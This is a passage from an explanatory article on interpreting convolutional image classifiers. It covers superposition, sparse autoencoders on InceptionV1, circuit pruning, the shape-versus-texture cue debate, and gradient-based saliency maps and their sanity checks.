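If the later units subtract 0.31 and replace negative results with zero, they handle the first row correctly, leaving only A, at 0.69. In the second row, only B remains, so the next layer would detect a feature that isn't in the image and miss the two that are. Errors like this are Olah's main worry about superposition. Until researchers understand how the features overlap, a circuit that looks simple may behave unexpectedly on unusual combinations of them.

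Researchers have demonstrated superposition directly only in such toy networks. Olah calls the evidence for it in large networks suggestive. The car unit is a good example of that evidence, because the network detected cars separately in one layer and mixed them with dogs in the next, so it is unlikely that the network failed to distinguish the two.

### The size of a single prediction

Even with units that each had a single meaning, there would be a great many to examine. A prediction by VGG-16, a plain network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, shows how many. Its convolutional layers add a border of zeros, so the feature maps in the first block keep the full 224 by 224 positions of the image. The first layer has 64 filters of 27 weights each and needs

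224 × 224 × 64 × 27 ≈ 87 million

multiplications. The second layer also has 64 filters, but each has 576 weights, which brings the count for that layer to 1.85 billion. All the convolutional layers together need 15.35 billion, and the fully connected layers add 0.12 billion. Someone who did one of these 15.47 billion multiplications every second, without a break, would finish after about 490 years.

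A computer does the same work in a fraction of a second, but a list of the products it calculates wouldn't explain the answer either, for the reason Creel gave. Circuits are useful because they shorten the list. Saying that a unit adds up short curves along an arc replaces thousands of products at every position in every image.

But finding such statements takes a lot of work. In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, but said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network. The team understood about 80% of the units in the early layers, and therefore a much smaller share in the later ones. They expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, although they say that the basic function of a family of units is usually clear at a glance. Nobody on the team had predicted units that respond to fine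 detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which seem to help find the boundary between an object and a blurred background.

### Selective units that the network can do without

A neuron can have a clear meaning and still matter little to the output. DeepMind (2018) describes an experiment in which Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons from a network and measured how much worse it became at classifying images. They compared neurons with clear response patterns, such as one that is active for cats and inactive for everything else, with confusing neurons that respond to seemingly random sets of images. The clear neurons were no more important than the confusing ones.

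This is a serious problem for explaining a network by describing its most readable units. If the confusing units contribute as much to the computation, an account that omits them is incomplete, however well it describes the rest. Olah lists the study among the literature sceptical of meaningful units.

Deleting a unit can understate its importance. If two units both detect wheels, and either one is enough for the network to recognize a car, an experimenter who deletes one unit at a time would see no change and conclude that neither matters. Overall accuracy can also hide a large but narrow effect. In a test with a thousand equally common classes, a network that can no longer recognize one of them loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Olah's team avoided this second problem when they removed the head-and-neck unit, because they looked at the images for which the circuit predicted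 a change.

### Looking for features instead of units

If superposition is the reason for polysemantic units, researchers should look for the features and not for single units. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. In its usual form, it takes a layer's responses x and computes

f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

where f lists the strengths of the features and x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x from them. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ plus λ times the sum of f. The second term keeps most features at zero. The columns of D are the features' directions.

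In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers that Olah's team had studied. In layers 3a and 3b, the autoencoders had eight times as many features as their input had units. The ten known curve detectors in 3b had left two large gaps in the range of orientations. Olah's team had partly explained these gaps by units that respond to two orientations at once. Gorton found additional curve features that filled most of the gaps. She also found that some previously uninterpretable units contribute to interpretable features, and that the autoencoders split some polysemantic units into separate parts.

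This supports superposition in a real network, since the missing curves were present in mixtures of units. A complete set of curve features shows that the layer represents these curves, but not how much the classification depends on them. Measuring that would require removing or changing the features and rerunning the later layers.

Later work found that features can be spread even more widely. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, and gives examples of superposition across layers as well as within them. The paper leaves understanding InceptionV1 as a whole to future work, and suggests that this will require automated methods.

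### One curve feature or many

A more basic criticism is that the number of features a researcher finds may depend on the method. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) object that a sparse autoencoder assumes one direction per feature. The orientation of a curve varies continuously, so an autoencoder with enough capacity will use a separate feature for each small range of orientations. Fel and colleagues argue that this split into many features comes from the method, not the network.

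Their alternative, the block-sparse featurizer, groups the directions into blocks and keeps only a few blocks active at a time, but an active block may use all its directions. The overall strength of a block's activation indicates whether a concept is present, and the activation's position within the block indicates which variant. When Fel and colleagues trained such a model on InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves in every orientation. As they turned a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's output traced a closed loop.

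They then split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in a full turn. The first three made up 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variance. The second wave has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which could explain the echoes in 3a. For example, a unit that responds with cos θ + 2 cos 2θ gives 3 at its preferred orientation, −2 at 90 degrees and 1 at 180 degrees. If the two waves had equal weights, the responses would be 2, −1 and 0, with no echo at 180 degrees.

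The block method also assumes that a layer's responses are sums of a few low-dimensional shapes. On artificial data that fit this assumption, blocks captured 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder captured about 53%. That proves little about real networks, and Fel and colleagues treat the assumption as a hypothesis. They have better evidence from DINOv3, a vision transformer. Blocks described its responses in fewer bits than single directions did for every model size the researchers compared, and the average block used only about three dimensions even when it had sixteen available.

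To find out how accurate such a description must be, they gradually coarsened DINOv3's responses and passed them to simple classifiers trained on the original responses. Accuracy at classifying images and marking object regions barely fell while the coarsened responses kept at least 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. These results give a standard for judging a reconstruction, but meeting it shows only that the information survives. The features might still divide that information differently from how later layers use it.

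Fel and colleagues intervened with their blocks in SDXL, an image generator, where moving along a block's curved surface changed the generated picture in a controlled way. Their account of InceptionV1's curves, however, comes from recording responses to drawings. It is neater than a description in terms of ten units or a long list of autoencoder features, but it doesn't establish whether the later layers process the curve as one thing. To find out, one would look at the weights from 3b into 4a.

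### Cutting a network down to one class

Other researchers start from the output and use a program to search for the circuit. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the work on InceptionV1 as a template and pruned the network, removing connections while preserving the response of a chosen feature. Recent studies apply the same approach to whole classes.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracts a circuit for each output unit of AlexNet and scores it by circuit substitution accuracy, a measure of how well the circuit can replace the original unit. The median circuit reached 85% of the unpruned network's score with only 5% of the connections. Andrade (2025) pruned the fully connected layers before the convolutional ones, and adjusted one number per circuit to correct for an overall shift in its responses. On 30 new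 ImageNet photographs per class, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network.

These circuits reproduce far more of a network's final behaviour than the account of the curve detectors does, but they explain much less. Even a circuit with only 5% of AlexNet's weights has about three million of them. The program finds which connections are sufficient for a class but doesn't describe what they compute. Olah's team needed months to work out such a description for the curve detectors.

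It is also doubtful that a pruned circuit does what the same connections do inside the full network. In the AlexNet study, pruning first raised the score, to a median peak of 188% of the unpruned baseline with 13.3% of the connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, the pruned circuit performs well partly because pruning has removed connections that conflicted with it. Different classes also shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their circuitry, so some of these circuits can hardly count as separate parts.

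Pruning therefore tests whether certain connections are enough to produce an answer, while deletion tests whether the network needs a particular part to produce it. The handwritten curve detectors passed a test of sufficiency, and the dog-head unit passed a test of necessity. An account of how a network computes something needs both kinds of evidence for the same circuit and on the same images, along with a description that a person can follow.

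### From a circuit to one answer

InceptionV1's unit 4a:406 at first seemed to be another curve detector, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues now regard it as a detector for tilted circles. If researchers confirmed this as thoroughly as they have confirmed the curve detectors, with handwritten weights and targeted deletions, they could explain why the unit responds to the rim of a pot in thousands of photographs, including ones not yet taken.

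Explaining why the network labelled one photograph "teapot" and not "coffeepot" would still require knowing how the six blocks of layers above 4a processed that response. A coffeepot also has a round rim, so the unit's output may have raised both scores equally. The difference between the scores depends on other units in those later blocks, where polysemantic units are common and the team's coverage was lowest.

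## Which cues decide a classification, and could the filters have told us?

The filter pictures suggested that a CNN's early layers detect edges, its middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and its late layers combine parts into objects such as cars. On this account, the network recognises a car by its shape. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton gave a version of this account in a 2015 review of deep learning. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call it the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, and count Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions of object parts among the evidence for it.

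Even if the shape hypothesis correctly describes what the units detect, it may be wrong about what decides the label. A network can contain detectors for wheels and car windows and still classify cars mostly by the look of paint and rubber. If shape decides the label, an object should keep its label when its surface changes but its outline stays the same. Ordinary photographs can't test this, because a photographed cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat.

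### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture altogether. Networks recognised black silhouettes much less often than people did, and did even worse on line drawings. But the networks had been trained only on photographs, so they may have failed because the drawings were unfamiliar.

The researchers therefore set the two cues against each other. They used style transfer, which redraws the content of one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures. All four networks had classified the original pictures correctly. ResNet-50, for example, labelled a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4% probability and a photograph of a cat "tabby" with 71.1%. When the cat was redrawn with elephant skin, the network's top label was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, and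 none of its top three labels was a cat.

People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To test whether the architecture causes this preference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape in 81% of cases. Someone who knew the architecture and training algorithm, but not the data, could not have predicted which cue the network would prefer.

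### Adding up evidence from small patches

If local detail is enough to classify ImageNet photographs, training does little to make a network learn whole shapes. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested whether local detail is enough by using a network that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its three-by-three filters replaced by one-by-one filters, so that each position in the last convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the image. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over the image, so a patch's location does not affect the classification.

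Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on ordinary and on repainted ImageNet images. The table shows how often the correct label was among the five with the highest scores.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

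Brendel and Bethge's own figures for the two larger patch sizes are slightly higher, at 80.5% and 87.6%. A 9-by-9-pixel patch covers only 81 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, but patches of this size are enough to place the correct label in the top five for most photographs. They help little on the repainted images, which confirms that repainting removes most of the local evidence.

A BagNet also makes part of each prediction easy to explain. The score for class c is

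s_c = (1/N) Σ w_c · f(p)

where the sum runs over the N patches p, f(p) is a list of 2,048 numbers that the network computes from one patch, and w_c holds the weights for the class. If four patches have scores of 8, 3, 1 and 0 for "teapot", the class score is 3, and the first patch contributes 2 of it. Its contribution would be the same if the other three patches showed something else. The difference between the scores for "teapot" and "coffeepot" is likewise an average of differences between patch scores, so the patches that favoured one label over the other are easy to find.

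Brendel and Bethge used this to explain mistakes and some surprising successes. Their BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs usually hold up their catch. In one image, both a BagNet and VGG-16 mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple. The BagNet's strongest evidence came from the edges of green cucumber pieces.

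But a deep network still computes f(p). A 33×33-pixel patch contains 3,267 colour values, and the sum over patches doesn't show how the network turned them into a score for "tench". The network may have used the outline of the fingers, the colour of the skin or the green behind them.

BagNets reach high accuracy using only local evidence, but this doesn't prove that ordinary CNNs classify images the same way. To compare them, Brendel and Bethge covered separate parts of an image, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the parts are far enough apart, the effects of covering each one add up exactly to the effect of covering them all. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little, but the interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

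VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy (79.4%, down from 90.1%) on images that a texture program had scrambled until many were hard for people to recognise. The evidence that a network behaves like a BagNet is therefore better for VGG-16 than for later networks, though the program matches statistics of a CNN's hidden-layer responses, which may make its images unusually easy for a similar CNN.

### Removing one cue at a time

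*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The texture in the images often includes colour and pieces of outline. It also covers the background, so it takes up more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think of shapes.

The second objection applies especially to networks that add up local evidence. Suppose that in ordinary photographs a cat's outline adds 3 to the score for "cat", and an elephant's skin adds 2 to the score for "elephant". If a cue-conflict image spreads the skin over the background and this doubles the skin's contribution to 4, the network classifies the image as "elephant", although it normally gives outlines more weight.

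Burgert and colleagues distinguish a preference between conflicting cues from reliance on a cue, meaning how much accuracy the network loses without it. They measured reliance on 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories by weakening one cue at a time:

- For global shape, they cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid.
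- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 0.2 seconds, and chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
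|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Modern training considerably reduces their reliance on local shape, even with the same architecture. Which cues a network uses also depends on the data. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. There were exceptions even within ImageNet. For example, the network relied unusually strongly on colour for the class "coffeepot".

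The word "inherently" is the least controversial part of this conclusion, since Geirhos and colleagues had already changed a ResNet-50's preference by changing its training images. They hypothesized that texture matters more than *global* shape. Burgert and colleagues' figures are compatible with that, because seven of their eight CNNs lost more accuracy from the texture filter than from the coarse shuffle.

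The disagreement is about local shape, and it arises partly because the two groups define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of bottles counts as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the outlines of parts as shape. By this second definition, a network that recognises a bird by its beak, wherever the beak appears, relies on local shape, but it can do this without representing how a bird's parts fit together.

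The large loss from the fine shuffle does not prove that networks combine parts over long distances either. Pieces in a six-by-six grid are about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet with 33-pixel windows would have only about 2% of them fall entirely inside a piece, so the shuffle would disrupt most of its evidence too. The new borders between pieces also do some harm. When Burgert and colleagues drew the borders from an eight-by-eight shuffle onto unshuffled photographs, the basic ResNet-50's score fell to 54.0%, while the shuffle itself lowered it to 6.9%.

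### Replies from 2026

Comparing the table's columns assumes that the methods remove similar amounts of useful information. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the texture filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape.

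This difference alone could reverse the result. Suppose that a cat image gets 3 points for texture and 2 for shape, the best rival class has 3.5, the filter weakens only texture, and the shuffle weakens only shape. The filter leaves "cat" with 2 + 0.52 × 3 = 3.56 points, so the network still classifies the image correctly, but the shuffle leaves it with 3 + 0.18 × 2 = 3.36, so the rival class wins. The experimenter would conclude that the network relies more on shape, although texture contributes more to the "cat" score.

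Jiang and colleagues therefore measured the damage on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. They weakened texture with ordinary blur and shape with a smooth distortion that bends the image. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion, so by this measure the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

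This is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The scale measures what the handcrafted features lose, which may differ from what a CNN loses. Blur also weakens contours more than the bilateral filter does. The change of methods may explain much of the reversal, because four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion at one fixed setting, before any matching.

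*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original images instead. People asked to name both cues in each image identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Their strong preference for shape may therefore be partly due to textures they could not recognise. The usual score also does not show how often a network recognises either cue, since 8% correct for shape and 2% for texture gives the same ratio as 80% and 20%.

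The set of permitted answers also affects the result. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of ImageNet's labels, CNNs named the shape class for 4% of the cue-conflict images on average and the texture class for 21%. When they allowed only the preselected classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Among answers that named either class, the share naming shape thus rose from 16% to 40% with the same networks and images.

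Kim and colleagues' replacement benchmark shows outlines and textures in separate images. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this benchmark and 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the outlines come from classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the textures from other classes, such as strawberries. The result shows that ResNet-50 recognises these outlines and textures about equally well, but it doesn't show which cue decides the classification when an image contains both.

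Jiang and colleagues point out that a classifier can prefer texture when texture and shape conflict and still rely strongly on shape in ordinary photographs, and this seems right. The experiments give good reason to doubt that standard CNNs depend mainly on an object's overall outline. Their results differ on how much of the local evidence is texture and how much is small pieces of shape, and the answer depends on how the experimenter defines and removes each.

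### Why a list of detectors could not settle the dispute

All these researchers based their arguments on the labels that networks gave to altered images. A catalogue of filters could not have shown which cues decide a classification, because two networks may contain exactly the same detectors even if one gives more weight to outlines and the other to fur.

Counting the units that detect objects and textures can mislead us about which cue a network relies on. In the fifth layer of the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied, people described far more units as object detectors than as texture detectors. That network had learned to recognise scenes, but a similar count for an ImageNet network would have given little reason to expect AlexNet to choose texture over shape in 57.1% of conflicts between the two. The labels are also ambiguous, since a unit labelled as a dog detector may be responding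 to fur.

Even a filter that does detect shape may have little influence on the classification. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that a network's intermediate layers can contain information about shape that doesn't determine its output.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) compared filters and cue preferences directly in *The Shape of Events*. They used an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so captures edges well. A network trained on its recordings was the teacher for ResNet-34s that classify ordinary photographs. One learned only from the teacher's predictions, and another also from the true labels. Both classified by shape much more often than an ordinary ResNet-34 did.

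The first network's first-layer filters were clearly smoother than the ordinary network's, and their weights for red, green and blue were more alike. Kihara and colleagues think this partly explains the network's preference for shape. But in the second network, the averages of these two properties over all filters stayed close to those of the ordinary network, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the change in its preference.

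## Can gradients explain a single prediction?

The experiments on shape and texture measure what a network does over hundreds of images. Explaining why it labelled one photograph "kettle" requires knowing what in that photograph the score depended on. Backpropagation, which computes how quickly the loss changes with each weight during training, can help show this. Once the network is trained, a program can hold the weights fixed and use the same backward pass to compute how quickly a class score changes with each pixel.

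### From the class score back to the pixels

Simonyan and colleagues applied this to image classifiers in 2013. If S is the score for the chosen class and x is the image, the plain gradient map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and one backward pass computes the rate at which the class score changes with each of them. Simonyan and colleagues drew the result as a picture, called a saliency map, by taking the largest absolute rate among the three colours at each position. A saliency map displays the gradient, whereas activation maximisation uses the same gradient to change an image step by step.

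In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every input. The gradient of the flat-price model is 3,000 per square metre and −10,000 per room for any flat. An owner can use it to work out how the predicted price would respond to a small extension. It does not explain why the predicted price of the 80-square-metre flat with three rooms was 25,000 above the average, because that depends on how this flat differs from the average one. In a CNN, the gradient varies from image to image because different units are active, but it still describes only how the output responds to small changes to one image.

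### A pixel that matters but has no gradient

Suppose a class score depends on the brightness x of one pixel, between 0 and 1, through a rectified unit (one that replaces negative values with zero):

S = 2 − 4 × max(0, 0.5 − x)

The unit responds to darkness, and its response lowers the class score. If the pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the unit outputs 0 and the score is 2. Making the pixel slightly brighter or darker leaves the unit at 0, so the gradient is zero and the saliency map shows nothing there. Yet if the pixel were black, the unit would output 0.5 and the score would fall to 0, so the score is high only because the pixel is bright.

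The gradient can also change abruptly when the score hardly does. As brightness rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score rises only from 1.96 to 2, but the gradient drops from 4 to zero. A deep network has many points where the gradient jumps like this, which may be one reason plain gradient maps look noisy.

### What each variant changes

*Integrated gradients* replaces the gradient at the image with an average along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x̄, often entirely black, and runs in a straight line to the actual image. For pixel j, the method computes

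IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xⱼ dα, with the gradient taken at x̄ + α(x − x̄)

In the example, the path runs from a brightness of 0 to 0.8. The gradient is 4 for the first 62.5% of the path, until the brightness reaches 0.5, and zero after that. The average gradient is 2.5, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 2, the difference between the scores of the bright pixel and the black one. For the flat, with the average flat as the baseline, the method again gives 30,000 for area and −5,000 for rooms.

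The choice of baseline strongly affects the values. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph always gets a value of zero, since xⱼ − x̄ⱼ is zero. The body of a black kettle would therefore get no credit, however much the network relied on it. Gradient × input, a simpler related method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, also gives black pixels a value of zero, and it still gives zero for the bright pixel in the example.

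*SmoothGrad* adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. With three copies, if a pixel's values are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, its gradients are 4, 0 and 0, and their average is 1.33.

*Striving for Simplicity* introduced *guided backpropagation*, which changes the backward pass at each rectified unit. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as combining ordinary backpropagation with the deconvnet that Zeiler and Fergus used to visualize filters. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal wherever either method would. The table shows what each rule passes on.

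| Unit's input in the forward pass | Backward signal | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces maps that look much cleaner than plain gradients, but it discards information about the class. Let a and b be two active units, and let the score for "teapot" be 2a − b and the score for "kettle" be a − 3b. The plain gradient sends 2 and −1 back to the units for "teapot", and 1 and −3 for "kettle". Guided backpropagation replaces the negative values with zero, so it sends 2 and 0 for "teapot", and 1 and 0 for "kettle". Programs rescale maps before displaying them, so the two pictures would be identical.

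*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over all Z positions of each feature map Aᵏ to get one weight per map, and then adds up the maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and E(x) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

If one feature map has a value of 3 at some position and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 1 there and a weight of −1, the position gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting map is coarse because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 positions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

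### Randomising the weights and the labels

All these methods produce maps in which a person can often recognise the object, but that is not enough to show that the methods work. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't rely on appearance.

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the first layer. After each stage, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. A map that explains what the trained network did should change greatly, since the randomised network no longer recognises anything.

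Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that the two guided methods had performed well on other measures of quality.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplication by the input explains this. If four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their gradients are random numbers such as 0.5, −2, 1 and −0.7, the products are 0, 0,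 1 and −0.7. Different random gradients would change the signs and sizes of the last two products, but the first two would always be zero, so the bright shape shows up in the map whatever the gradient is.

For the second test, the team trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, each time once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones. The networks trained on shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of them but were no more accurate than chance on new images. Gradient maps again differed substantially between the two kinds of network. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation marked most of the digit as positive evidence even in the network trained on shuffled labels.

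Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The guided backpropagation maps were the most similar to the detector's output. People who see the outline of a bird in such a map and know that the network classified the image as "junco" may conclude that the outline was the reason.

### Why edges appear whatever the network decided

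Adebayo and colleagues traced the edges to the architecture, using a network with one three-by-three filter, a rectifier and a sum over all positions. A row of pixels and a filter with two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the pixels be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, and let the filter have the arbitrary weights (−1, 0.5). On two equal pixels the response is negative, so the rectifier sets it to zero. Only where the row jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 is the response positive, at −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. The gradient of the output with respect to the six pixels is therefore

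0, 0, −1, 0.5, 0, 0

The map marks the edge, although the filter is untrained and the network has no classes. With the opposite weights, (1, −0.5), the filter is active everywhere except at the jump, and the map marks the edge again. In general, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions are active, a pattern that stays the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

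The contributions of a deep network's many filters may cancel out. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out when this happens in a network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a rectifier and a fully connected layer. If there are enough filters, the plain gradient is random noise, while guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

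The reason is easiest to see with a patch of two pixels and the four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The patch (1, 0) activates the first two filters, which add up to (2, 0), the same patch but twice as bright. The patch (0, 1) activates the first and third, which add up to (0, 2). With many random filters, the same happens for any patch, because the active filters all point partly in the direction of the patch and cancel out on average in every other direction.

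This works only if the filters enter the sum with positive weights. Guided backpropagation ensures this by deleting negative backward signals. The plain gradient keeps those signals, so for the patch (1, 0) and class weights of 1 and −1 it gives (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. A deconvnet does not exclude filters that were inactive in the forward pass, so it also produces noise in this simple network. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling, which passes on mostly active responses, the deconvnet also recovered much of the image.

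Small filters are essential for a close recovery. According to the theory, about a thousand are enough if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. A fully connected network needs far more hidden units, because each one covers the whole image. In one experiment, 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture of a cat than 64 convolutional filters did.

For trained networks, the argument is only approximate. Trained first-layer filters respond to edges and ignore flat patches, so guided backpropagation recovers the image with the flat parts missing. The result is the same for every class, although it looks like a selection of the important parts. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a trained VGG-16 by comparing maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. Plain gradient maps differed much more between classes than guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps did. They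 also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, but the other two hardly changed.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A program that drew a new random picture for every network would pass a randomisation test perfectly and explain nothing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accordingly treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from it. Its vision transformer produces its own maps, and the rank correlation between these and the maps of randomised versions was low. The paper takes this to suggest that the marked regions are what the model sees. The result rules out a fixed edge detector, but a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong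 regions.

A method may also fail even if its maps are accurate. The corners of an MNIST image are black for nearly every digit, so they contain no information. A network has to tell the images apart by their strokes, whether it learns the true labels or memorises shuffled ones, and a perfectly accurate map would mark the strokes in both cases. Chowers and Weiss also found that networks trained on true and random labels have first layers with very similar sensitivities. We should therefore expect some similarity between their maps.

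Whether a method passes can also depend on how similarity is measured. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass. But on structural similarity, one of their measures, Grad-CAM's maps for the randomised Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may make any two of them score as similar on this measure.

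These objections weaken the case against gradient × input and integrated gradients more than the case against guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues changed only the class, not the weights or the image, so neither shared strokes nor similar first layers can explain their result, which the theory also predicts.

### What attributions that add up cannot guarantee

The values from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, as they did for the bright pixel and the flat. SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, has the same property. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods of this kind can still be useless for predicting what would happen if a feature were a little different, which people often use them to do.

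The theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the values add up in the way just described, averaged over the baselines if there is more than one. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

It also makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some range around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. A black baseline does so for any pixel that is clearly brighter than black. Second, the class of models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour inside the range, it contains models that behave that way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Networks with rectified units satisfy this if they are large enough.

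A single pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a black baseline shows the idea. Consider two models:

- The first has the score x, so it rises steadily from 0 to 0.8.
- The second rises at rate 2 until the brightness is 0.6, where the score is 1.2, and then falls at rate 2. At 0.8, its score is also 0.8.

Both start from 0, so completeness requires any such method to give the pixel the value 0.8 in both models. Yet brightening the pixel raises the first score and lowers the second. In a third model, the score could rise and then fall back to 0 at exactly 0.8, so the pixel would get the value 0 even though the score is falling at that point.

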